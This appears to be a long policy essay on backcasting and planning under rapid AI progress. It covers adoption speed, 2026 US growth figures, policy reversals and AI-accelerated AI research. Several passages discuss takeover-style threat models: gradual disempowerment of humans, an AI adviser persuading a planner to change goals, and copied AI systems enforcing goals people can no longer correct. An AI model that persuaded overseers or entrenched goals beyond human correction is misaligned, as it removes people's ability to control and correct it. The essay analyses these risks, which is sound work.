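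Safety is one limit on how fast AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as criminal risk scores. Most still relied on simple statistical models that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which in practice meant that the doctor already suspected sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

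Organisations also need time to rearrange their work. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. They had to learn how to do this by experiment.

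AI developers face a similar limit when they need real-world experience. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers had to make each round of driving safe before attempting a larger one. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this process in every sector, and sometimes in every company.

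Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that economic change will be gradual even if AI capabilities advance very quickly. They repeated this in a September 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They cite air traffic control as an institution that resists change, since it still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are plain. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

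The guide's evidence on how people use AI is weaker than its evidence on hospitals and factories. According to the guide, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its slower "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them, but use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. A single product update removed most of this barrier to use, and it is hard to imagine an update doing the same for air traffic control.

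### The case for an industrial explosion

Binder (2026) argues the opposite in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. The argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Binder defines as AI that can do the work humans can do, at a competitive cost. It does not assume new technology or AI that improves itself. Binder thinks current systems are not close to AGI.

The argument starts from the claim that an AI system able to do every remote job, including those that need real-time control and spatial reasoning, should also be able to operate robots. The machinery is not the obstacle, because people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. Robots would also be cheap. If one costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working around the clock.

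Cheap robots would remove the main limit on growth, which is the supply of workers. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would be pointless because there would be nobody to staff them. If factories could build robots to do the work, owners could reinvest nearly everything, and growth would compound.

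Binder estimated the speed from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder then calculated the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if robots and computer chips replaced workers. Physical output doubled roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, the growth rate would hardly change, because they make up a small part of total output.

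Those rates apply to an economy that is already automated. Binder also modelled the transition from today's economy, which has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. In this model, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because power plants need so much capital.

In the stock model, existing power plants with a 25-year lifespan would still make up 42% of capacity four years into this build-out, and 19% after six. Builders would have to add about seven times as much capacity as usual in the first four years. So even in Binder's account, the existing power system remains important for several years after AGI arrives. After that, plant turnover is no longer a useful guide to how fast the system changes.

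### Where the two cases part

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that Binder's starting point will be a single event. They expect that as AI takes over some tasks, people will move to others, so the work AI would have to master will keep changing. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay, asks whether developers can build AGI in a laboratory or need feedback from real-world use. If they need that feedback, slow adoption also slows capability gains, and Binder's calculation starts much later.

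Narayanan and Kapoor's examples are mostly existing institutions that have to change, while Binder's machine economy could start on empty land and would need neither human labour nor supplies from the non-automated economy. The history of electrification partly supports both sides. Adding motors to an old factory achieved little, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but once someone had discovered the better layout, a company building a new factory could use it from the start. Binder expects AI workers to spread as newly arrived skilled labourers would, and much faster than cars or trains did.

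Binder accepts that regulation will slow the build-out but thinks no government could stop it for long, since the factories and their profits would go to a more permissive neighbour. This seems right for factories that can move, but much less convincing for a city's sewers, hospitals and power lines, which have to be where the people are.

Binder's answer to tasks that AI cannot do has a similar gap. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other 19 could do that task. This works for a task like inspecting welds, but freed workers cannot approve a grid connection or rule on a planning appeal until a government gives them the authority.

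A few years of diffusion takes up the whole horizon of a planner who looks three years ahead. Binder calls a delay of that length a rounding error when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and for an economic historian it may be.

Public services, fixed networks and anything that needs the consent of people nearby will probably still change slowly. New factories and the machines inside them will probably change quickly if AI reaches the level Binder assumes, though nobody has been able to test that part of the argument yet.

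### American growth and productivity in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). At that rate, an economy doubles in about 16 years. Growth has averaged 3.1% since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). The bureau first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to the AI build-out, software investment and consumer spending.

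However, one quarter is a poor guide. In Brown's figures, growth was just 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) cites a running estimate of 2.9% for the quarter after the surge.

Quarterly productivity figures are similarly volatile. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and 4.9% in the third (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Over the year to the third quarter, it grew by 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, clearly above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

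An industrial explosion should be most visible in manufacturing, but there is no sign of one there. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year, and manufacturing output has grown by only 0.1% a year since 2019. Output per hour in nonfinancial corporations rose by 5% over the year, which may encourage people who think AI is already raising productivity, but the bureau's release does not estimate how much of that increase, if any, came from AI.

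Investment is growing much faster. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports first estimates that business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7% in the quarter, and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4%. If the 37.4% rate continued, annual spending on such equipment would double in a little over two years. The effect on American output is smaller than these figures suggest because companies imported much of the equipment, as Econbrowser points out.

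Investment in housing fell by 3.3% in the same quarter. Wiseman blames high mortgage rates, while Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says data centres squeezed out home building. If Rainey is right, the fall is a small example of what Binder expects after AGI, when investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Someone backcasting from a housing target could then no longer treat the availability of builders as an external condition unaffected by AI.

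By these figures, AI has not yet transformed the American economy. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cited a similar reading of the data by the journalist Derek Thompson, who pointed to average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. But ordinary growth in 2026 does little to show which side is right about the future, because both would have predicted it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary growth for years, and Binder expects it until AGI arrives.

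Gross domestic product (GDP) may also be the wrong measure to watch. It includes spending on a data centre when a company builds it, before anyone knows how useful it will be. Binder avoids GDP because the prices of machine-made goods would fall so far in an industrial explosion that money values would become misleading. Electricity generated and robots produced would be better indicators for a planner and are easy to count.

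### What the world looks like when AI research is automated

A planner also needs to know how much of the economy AI will have changed before it takes over AI research. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) contrasts two paths. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress, so AGI arrives in a world much like today's. In a "turbocharged economy", AI first speeds up growth and research across many sectors, and societies learn by trial and error to live with AI agents, so the intelligence explosion comes later, in a world that has already changed a great deal.

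On the silent path, today's lead times, laws and agencies remain a sound basis for planning until the breakthrough, but planners get no warning of it from growth statistics. Afterwards, the physical build-out would start from roughly today's factories and power stations, so Binder's transition of several years would apply unless the new AI systems found a much quicker way to build. Planners get more warning on the turbocharged path, but the plan's outside conditions start to shift well before AGI. Forethought expects that governments may struggle to keep up and that quite different groups may be in power.

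Forethought is not very convinced by the case for concentrating on the silent path. It argues that current AI systems seem close to being able to power large changes, and that technology rarely advances in big jumps. A year later, the evidence fits the silent path somewhat better than that argument suggests. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic, yet American productivity is growing at close to its long-run rate. This evidence is weak, because people can adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough, but it does mean that a planner should not wait for the economy to change before preparing for automated AI research.

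### Fast and slow parts in one timetable

Decades-long timing still makes sense for transmission routes, housing, street layouts and ports, which cannot move and usually need local consent. Nothing in the recent data suggests that the Dutch study's lead times for land use and infrastructure have shortened. Such timing also makes sense for retiring existing equipment when the goal is an amount, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide. If an industrial explosion comes, these dates may be too cautious. A planner who started early would then have spent some money sooner than necessary, while one who counted on the explosion and was wrong would miss the target by many years.

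A planner can still count back from a target date for power stations, data centres and chip factories, but their lead times are only a few years each and could change while the plan is under way. AI software has no lead time that would justify a date in the 2030s.

Most plans combine parts that take years with parts that take months, and a single timetable suits them badly. Suppose a health authority wants to open a hospital in 2032 that relies heavily on AI. If the grid connection takes five years and construction takes three, the authority has to apply for the connection in 2027 and start building in 2029. Choosing and installing the AI system might take six months, so that can wait until the middle of 2031.

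An authority that settled all the main components at the start would choose the AI system in 2027 and design the wards around it. The hospital would open with software that was five years old and probably long out of date. If the authority instead put off the grid application until it was clear what AI would be able to do, it would get up-to-date software, but the hospital would open years late.

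Reviewing software and infrastructure on the same schedule causes similar trouble. Monthly reviews might suit the software, but a grid operator that reconsidered a power line's route each time the AI forecasts changed might never build the line.

The most expensive mistake is probably to size a long-lived asset using an estimate that won't hold for long. Utilities run this risk when they build gas plants to match this year's forecast of demand from AI data centres. If AI developers then find ways to use less electricity, or move to another region, the forecast will be out of date within a year or two, but the utilities' customers may keep paying for the plants for decades.

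## The planner who must last until the end state

A backcast needs a planner to choose the end state, order the steps and then keep to them. A research team can help with the first two jobs and finish in a year or so, but the third lasts as long as the pathway. Power lines and gas plants remain after the government that approved them loses office, but somebody still has to take the later steps. An official who applies for a hospital's grid connection in 2027 relies on somebody still wanting the hospital in 2031.

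### Who is supposed to act

Josefin Wangel's 2011 review of backcasting studies found that they mostly describe what should change, with much less on who would change it. A companion paper, *Change by whom?*, proposed ways of adding actors and governance. *Governing the transition to low-carbon futures* (2011), a survey of energy scenarios for 2050, similarly found that most scenario builders analysed the effects of well-defined, uniform policy instruments, while fewer considered how institutions would have to change. Such a scenario can introduce a carbon tax in whatever year the analyst picks, without considering whether legislators would pass it.

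Later methods partly fill the gap. Kishita and colleagues describe a version by Quist that includes a "what-how-who" analysis and a separate step for putting the results into practice. They also observe that some studies start from a goal without stating for whom it is preferable. Even when a team names the responsible actors, it usually does so once, during the study, and the list can be out of date five years later. Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026), in *Walking together by asking questions*, still treat the role of change agents as an open question for backcasters. They propose borrowing from prefiguration, in which a movement tries to live by its desired arrangements now. Such a group depends less on its successors because it already has part of its end state. This can work for a housing cooperative, but people can't use a decarbonised national grid before it exists.

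*Whose future?* (Böhnert, 2025) makes a more basic criticism of long-term governance, the field that deals with slow problems such as nuclear waste and the energy transition. Böhnert argues that writers in the field assume time runs in a straight, governable line from short-term to long-term problems, treat futures as endpoints, and assume a unified "we". One example is a 2009 case for long-term environmental governance that repeatedly refers to what "we" know, study and may lose. Somebody has to construct this "we", and in doing so they also decide whose problems count.

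Böhnert does not discuss backcasting, but the criticism applies to it because some group chooses the end state. In practice, people who had no part in that choice have little reason to keep to it when they come to power. Böhnert would give many different voices a central place, which would make an end state harder to agree on, though perhaps also harder to overturn.

### A planner with perfect foresight

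Energy modellers have worked out in detail what a planner who never fails would do. Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising for the long game*, reviewed 308 studies that used optimisation models to find pathways for countries or larger regions. In 71% of them, the modellers assumed perfect foresight. They supplied costs, demand and policies for every period up to the end date, and a solver found the investments with the lowest total cost. In simplified form, it minimises

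Σ *DF*ₘ × (*CAPEX*ₘ + *OPEX*ₘ)

where *m* runs over the years in which the planner can invest, *CAPEX* is the cost of building and *OPEX* the cost of running the system. The discount factor *DF* makes later costs count for less. At a discount rate of 5%, €1,000 spent in 2050 counts as €142 in 2010, and at 10% it counts as €22.

A single calculation sets the plan for every year, so this imaginary planner never has a reason to change it. Another 11% of the studies used myopic foresight, in which the solver handles one investment period at a time and cannot undo earlier decisions. Only 2% used something in between. For most of the rest, the reviewers could not tell which approach was used.

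Foresight can affect the path to a long-term mix of power plants more than the mix itself. In *Which model features matter?* (2020), runs with and without foresight sometimes ended with similar mixes. But the runs with perfect foresight left some good wind sites unused until better turbines became available in 2040, and burned gas in the meantime, while the myopic runs built the wind farms between 2025 and 2035. When the carbon price rose slowly, one myopic run also used coal plants to meet 10% to 20% of demand from 2035 onwards. With foresight, the solver avoided those plants because the rising price would have made them unprofitable.

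Fuso Nerini, Keppo and Strachan (2017), in *Myopic decision making in energy system decarbonisation pathways*, estimated the cost of short-sighted planning. They ran a model of the British energy system three times, each time requiring an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The simulated planner considered all 40 years together in the first run, looked 20 years ahead and replanned every ten in the second, and looked ten years ahead and replanned every five in the third. With a shorter view, the planner delayed building infrastructure for electric and hydrogen vehicles until it was too late for the vehicles to spread fast enough, and then had to make deeper and more expensive cuts elsewhere. Looking 20 years ahead added just over £100 billion to the total cost by 2050, and looking ten years ahead added more than £500 billion. The extra cost of the 20-year view appeared only around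 2040, long after the ministers responsible would have retired.

That planner never loses office and never drops the target, so a real one could do much worse. The penalty depends heavily on how quickly technology can spread. When the researchers doubled the maximum speed of adoption, 20-year foresight cost about the same as perfect foresight, and the penalty for ten-year foresight halved. When they halved the speed, the planner with ten-year foresight could not reach the target at all. They also accept that short-sighted, adaptive planning may do better when the future is very uncertain, because it doesn't rely on a single forecast. Short-sighted planning is therefore probably acceptable for AI software, which organisations can replace in months, but not for the grid.

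Even perfect foresight extends only to the last year in the model. As Ruiz Manuel and colleagues explain, investments near that date have little time to pay off within the calculation, so the solver tends to select equipment that is cheap to build and expensive to run, such as gas turbines. Modellers can reduce this distortion by running the model past the target year. In a three-year plan, every investment is near the end. A government planning only for an end state in 2029 would have little reason to pay for anything that becomes useful in 2031.

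### How planners fail to last

Outside the models, a planner can fail to persist in four ways:

- Someone else takes over, through an election, a coup, a merger or a new chief executive.
- The planner stays but comes to want something else. An AI adviser could bring this about by persuasion, as well as by offering better information.
- The planner stays and wants the same end state, but no longer has the power to bring it about.
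- The planner hands the decisions to someone else on purpose.

The right safeguard depends on which of these a planner is guarding against. A law that binds later governments offers some protection against an election, but none against companies that have become too powerful for any government to regulate. Loss of power is also the hardest to notice, because the same people may still hold the same offices.

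A deliberate handover need not be a failure. Governments have handed control of interest rates to central banks because they expected the banks to keep inflation down more reliably. Such a transfer can make a pathway safer if the new planner accepts the end state and the old one can take the decisions back. It is much less clear whether the old planner could take decisions back from AI systems. In one AI scenario, such a handover is planned for 2040.

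### Why a planner abandons its own plan

A planner may also stay in office and keep its power but not carry out its plan. Economists call this time inconsistency, and it has two distinct causes.

Robert Strotz described the first in the 1950s. Suppose a government counts this year's costs and benefits in full and all later ones at half their value. A safety measure costs 6 in the year it starts and brings a benefit of 10 the year after. In 2026, the government considers starting in 2027. Both amounts are in the future, so the measure is worth 5 − 3 = 2, and the government includes it in the plan. In 2027, the cost is immediate and counts in full, so the measure is worth 5 − 6 = −1. The government postpones it to 2028, when it again appears to be worth 2. The government may postpone it every year in this way, even though the measure has not changed.

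In *How can energy system models align with the real-world tragedy of the horizon?*, Koutsandreas and Keppo (2026) built this habit into a model of Greece's power sector. Every year, their simulated planner drew up a new plan that ran to 2070, and discounted distant years at higher rates than near ones. Under a carbon price, some early plans included up to ten times as much gas-fired electricity in 2050 as the planner eventually used. With a different discount curve, the planner neglected wind power for so long that it could not catch up by 2050. A fixed budget for total emissions kept the plans much steadier. Koutsandreas and Keppo do not claim that officials discount the future in either of these ways. Their planner also had to keep to the budget, which a real government could break.

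The second cause remains even if the planner's goals and discounting never change. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate it with houses on a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there and announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But people know that once enough houses are standing, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them, so they build and the government pays for the defences.

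For example, suppose a government announces that from 2029 it will shut down any hospital AI system that has not passed a safety audit. An audit costs a developer 3 and a shutdown costs it 10, so developers who believe the announcement will pay for the audit. If they all skip it, the government must choose in 2029 between removing systems that hospitals depend on, at a loss to the public of 8, and leaving them in place, at a loss of 5. It will choose the smaller loss and leave them in place. Developers can predict this, so they skip the audit, and the public suffers a loss that a believable threat would have prevented.

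The best plan in this example relies on a promise that influences people before the government has to keep it. Once they have acted, the government does better by breaking the promise. Even an intelligent government faces this problem, and Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness isn't the cause.

Backcasts are especially prone to this problem because they set out unpopular steps long in advance. If Dutch residents had doubted that their carbon budgets would shrink as announced, they would have kept buying large cars, and each cut would have hurt more voters.

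### The arithmetic of persistence

If a plan has the same chance *p* of reversal every year, its chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table gives some values.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Survives 3 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 22% | 0.6% | almost never |

These rates are only illustrative. If the chance of losing the planner is 10% a year, the planner will almost certainly be gone before a 30-year backcast ends, but will probably last through a three-year one. This is the main advantage of short horizons, and it partly makes up for the lack of time to prepare.

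The advantage shrinks if planners also change faster. If the yearly chance of a change of planner is 40%, a three-year plan survives only 22% of the time. A 30-year plan at 10% a year still does worse, surviving 4% of the time, and the yearly chance for the three-year plan would have to reach 65% before the two were equal. Plans that need several planners are more fragile. If three governments must all keep to an agreement and each has an independent 10% yearly chance of leaving, the agreement survives three years only 39% of the time.

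A constant yearly chance is a simplification, because the risk is concentrated around elections. A three-year American plan that starts in December 2026 would have to survive the inauguration of January 2029, while one that starts just after that inauguration would end before the next.

The formula also treats every reversal as final, although later governments often restore what earlier ones dropped. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of reversal in each year it is in force, and a 30% chance of revival in each year it is not. Over a long period, it will be in force about three quarters of the time. That may be enough for a 30-year plan to build railways. But a revival takes more than three years on average, so a three-year plan that loses its planner will usually reach its deadline before it is revived.

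### Reversals in AI policy

AI policy has already had several notable reversals. The European Union's AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for most duties on high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants, and gave AI in regulated products another year. An amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. This was a mild reversal, since the EU delayed the deadlines but kept its goal. But companies that had prepared for August 2026 gained little from being ready on time, and they may take the next deadline less seriously.

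In the United States, President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. His successor, President Trump, revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Trump's own tone has shifted too. On 14 September 2026, he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Less than three weeks later, he set up a task force on the subject, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Changes of tone do not alter any law, but these would have confused a planner who tried to predict federal policy from them.

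The third case is the AI developer Anthropic, which committed in September 2023 to pausing the development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a critical public statement cited that decision in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Outsiders can read the decision as a change of goals or as a loss of power, since a company that stops alone cannot stop its competitors. An agreement between developers would help with a loss of power but do little about a change of goals.

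Climate policy has reversed just as quickly. Australia's carbon price lasted from 2012 to 2014. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The AI cases therefore don't show that planners have become less reliable.

The three reversed commitments lasted about 23 months on average, which would correspond to a yearly reversal rate of around 40%. The true rate is presumably lower, because this average leaves out commitments that did not fail, such as the AI Act's bans on certain uses, which took effect on schedule in February 2025. Three cases are also too few to estimate the rate.

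A policy reversal does more damage to an AI plan than to a climate plan. The EU's longest delay was 16 months, which is 4% of a 30-year horizon and 44% of a three-year one. Climate policy also tends to have effects that outlast it. A wind farm built with a subsidy keeps generating power after a new government ends the subsidy, but an AI developer can stop reporting its test results the day after the requirement ends.

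### Planners who stay in office and lose their influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes the most serious argument about planners losing power: people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. States, companies and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to do the work, pay the taxes and fight the wars. If AI systems can do most of this better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less and be under less pressure to serve their interests.

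*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how this would happen. People would lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. AI-generated content would change the direction of culture. AI would eventually run the state effectively, but citizens would have no means of taking part. The process would be slow and, in practice, irreversible.

This would be a failure for a backcast, but no election or resignation would mark it. A transport ministry in 2040 might have the same goals and legal powers as today, while its revenue came from companies run by AI systems and its officials could no longer check the analysis they relied on. Its orders might then have very little effect. A reviewer who checked only whether the ministry still supported the plan would miss the problem.

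Jedlička thinks events are unlikely to unfold this way. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, like similar ones, includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds the process back, and its society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In past technological change, people interpreted what was happening, organised and fought over it. Expectations alone can have large effects, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore expects that the most consequential disruption may come from people anticipating powerful AI, perhaps before it exists, and calls this a "social singularity".

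This is a good objection to treating quiet decline as the default, but a weaker reason to think that resistance would work. Strikes succeed because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need may disappear. Much then depends on whether people act while they still have something to withhold. Jedlička expects the social reaction to begin before or during the spread of AI, which would be early enough, but supports this mainly with historical analogies offered as guides, not proof.

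Even if the critique is right, it does little to help backcasting, because a society that fights over AI will probably replace its governments and rewrite its policies more often. On Jedlička's account, the planner might keep its power, but it would be less likely to stay in office or keep the same goals.

### Binding a planner to a goal that may be wrong

Laws, treaties or independent agencies can bind unreliable planners to a goal, but they make a bad goal as hard to abandon as a good one. Kydland and Prescott favour rules because, without them, nothing makes later policymakers consider how their choices affect what people do today.

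A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose reaching the right end state is worth 1 and reaching a mistaken one costs *H*. Let *q* be the chance that the goal is mistaken. A binding plan always reaches its goal, so it is worth (1 − *q*) − *qH*. A flexible planner always drops a mistaken goal in time, but keeps a right one only with probability *s*, so flexibility is worth *s*(1 − *q*). Binding is better when

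*q* < (1 − *s*) / (1 − *s* + *H*)

When *H* is 1, a mistaken goal does as much harm as a right one does good. A planner with a three-year plan and a 10% yearly chance of reversal should then bind itself only if the chance of being wrong is below about 21%. With a 40% yearly chance of reversal, the threshold rises to 44%, because a flexible plan would probably not survive. If a mistaken goal does five times as much harm, the threshold at that 40% chance falls to 14%.

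This favors flexibility, since real planners often notice mistakes late, but it shows the main disagreement. People who worry most about short-lived governments and companies will want firm commitments, unlike those who worry most about choosing the wrong future. Rapid AI progress strengthens both worries, because it may make planners change course more often and it raises the chance that an end state described today will turn out to be mistaken, like the target for laboratory staff that stops making sense once AI systems do the research.

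Planners can reduce the conflict by choosing which decisions to bind. In the Greek model, the fixed carbon budget steadied the plans but left the planner free to choose the technologies and the timing. Rules can also allow for changing circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that prescribe the same action in all circumstances from rules that prescribe different responses to different circumstances, with both settled in advance. A flood rule of the first kind would forbid all relief, while one of the second kind might allow it only for houses built before the rule. The second kind is probably better suited to AI, but whoever writes it must foresee the circumstances that matter and find measurements that stay valid. Some AI measurements have gone out of date within 14 months.

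Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 put a firm 2050 emissions target into law but kept the route flexible, leaving it to a series of five-year carbon budgets. Parliament could still correct the target, and in 2019 it raised it from an 80% cut to net zero. Parliament can also abandon the target. In October 2025, the Conservative Party, which had supported the act in 2008, promised to repeal the act.

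AI could remove this possibility of repeal. Officials retire and voters change their minds, but a government could instruct AI systems to enforce a goal, then copy those systems and keep them running long after everyone who chose the goal had died. The goal would persist, but if it were mistaken, people might be unable to correct it. Planners who want a commitment to outlast the next election should be far more reluctant to make one that no later government could undo.

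## AI systems as actors inside the pathway

In a conventional backcast, technology is either a tool or an outside condition. AI systems are a tool when a government uses them to enforce a goal. The small hybrid car in the Dutch transport study is also a tool, since companies build it, the government promotes it and drivers buy it. Battery progress is an outside condition when an analyst assumes that batteries will get 5% cheaper every year, whatever the planner does.

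AI agents do not fit well in either place. They already do some of the research that produces better AI, so a plan's early steps can change how fast technology improves later. Agents that carry out the plan's measures may do so in ways nobody intended, and many will work for people who do not share the planner's aims.

### When the plan changes the pace of technology

The idea that AI could speed up its own development dates back to at least 1964, when the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that observers disagree about whether today's use of AI in research is the beginning of this process or something more mundane.

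A minimal model shows what the disagreement is about. Let *C* be the capability of the best AI systems, measured by how much useful research they can do, and suppose that it grows at the speed

d*C*/d*t* = *k* × *C*^*r*

where *k* is a constant and *r* is the strength of the feedback. Each doubling of *C* then takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is below 1, doublings get slower, even though AI is helping. If *r* is exactly 1, they all take the same time and growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, they get faster. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

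| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months | 3.3 times | 26 times |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 4 times | 1,024 times |
| 1.5 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months | 5.8 times | infinite after 20.5 months |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the last entry means only that some limit missing from the model has to take over within 20 months.

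After one year, the highest and lowest results differ by a factor of less than two, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. After five years, they are far apart. A planner therefore can't watch AI for a year, work out *r* and then set dates for 2031.

In the model, AI progress also stops being an outside condition, because the plan's own steps can speed it up. If *r* is 1 and an early step, such as building public data centres for AI research, raises *k* by 10%, capability doubles 11 times in five years instead of 10 times, and ends up twice as high. The Dutch pathway, by comparison, had only a small effect on economic growth.

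### What computing power and experiments allow

The value of *r* depends on several things that pull in different directions. Researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

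In this model, ten times as much labour makes progress only about 3.5 times faster. To make it ten times faster, a developer would also need ten times the computing power.

The two formulas can be combined. Suppose AI systems do the research, so that labour grows in proportion to *C*. Suppose also that good ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling of *C* takes 2^*b* times as much research input as the last. If *E* is the computing power available for experiments, then

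d*C*/d*t* = *k* × *C*^(1.55 − *b*) × *E*^0.45

With *E* fixed, *r* is 1.55 − *b*. It is above 1 only when *b* is below 0.55, that is, when each doubling is less than about 46% harder than the one before. Nobody knows *b* well enough to say whether *r* is above 1 for AI research.

Developers have so far avoided a fixed *E* by buying more chips. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their computing power faster than the world as a whole because other organisations hold most of it. Within a few years the leading developers may own a much larger share, and their growth would then depend on how fast the world makes chips. The feedback would then depend partly on factories and power stations, which take several years to build. The formula probably also exaggerates how far labour can replace experiments. It assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of computing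 power, but a real team that has analysed all its results must wait for the next one.

The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic gives some idea of how much these limits matter. It was about twofold, with a range that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much more researchers must be getting done to produce this result:

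- Better software is only one source of capability, and the other, computing power for training, did not speed up. Software progress must therefore have become two to three times faster.
- If labour and experiments matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or about four to nine times.
- Ideas have been getting harder to find at the new pace, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

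By this estimate, a tenfold gain in research labour has only doubled the pace of capability progress. This feedback effect may strengthen, since METR's evaluators saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted their analysis of the bottlenecks, along with other evidence.

Tadepalli disputes METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Faster researchers can use more computing power, so Anthropic had good reason to give them more. After allowing for that, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half and sees this as a reason to favour rules that restrict computing power for research. If that is right, a government that wants a slower pathway could use such a rule to slow it. A plan that includes the rule would be odd if it also listed the pace of AI as an outside condition.

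### How much AI research AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better agents may not explain the whole increase.

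Agents' success also varied widely with the type of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. This unevenness limits the overall gain in speed. If agents made half of a project ten times faster and the other half no faster, the whole project would go only 1.8 times faster.

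An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that people still made most of the important choices. By mid-August, agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in the research organisation, up from less than one before June. But over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

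Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether AI models can make one of those choices, deciding which experiment to run next. They wrote eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code every time. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each problem, worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

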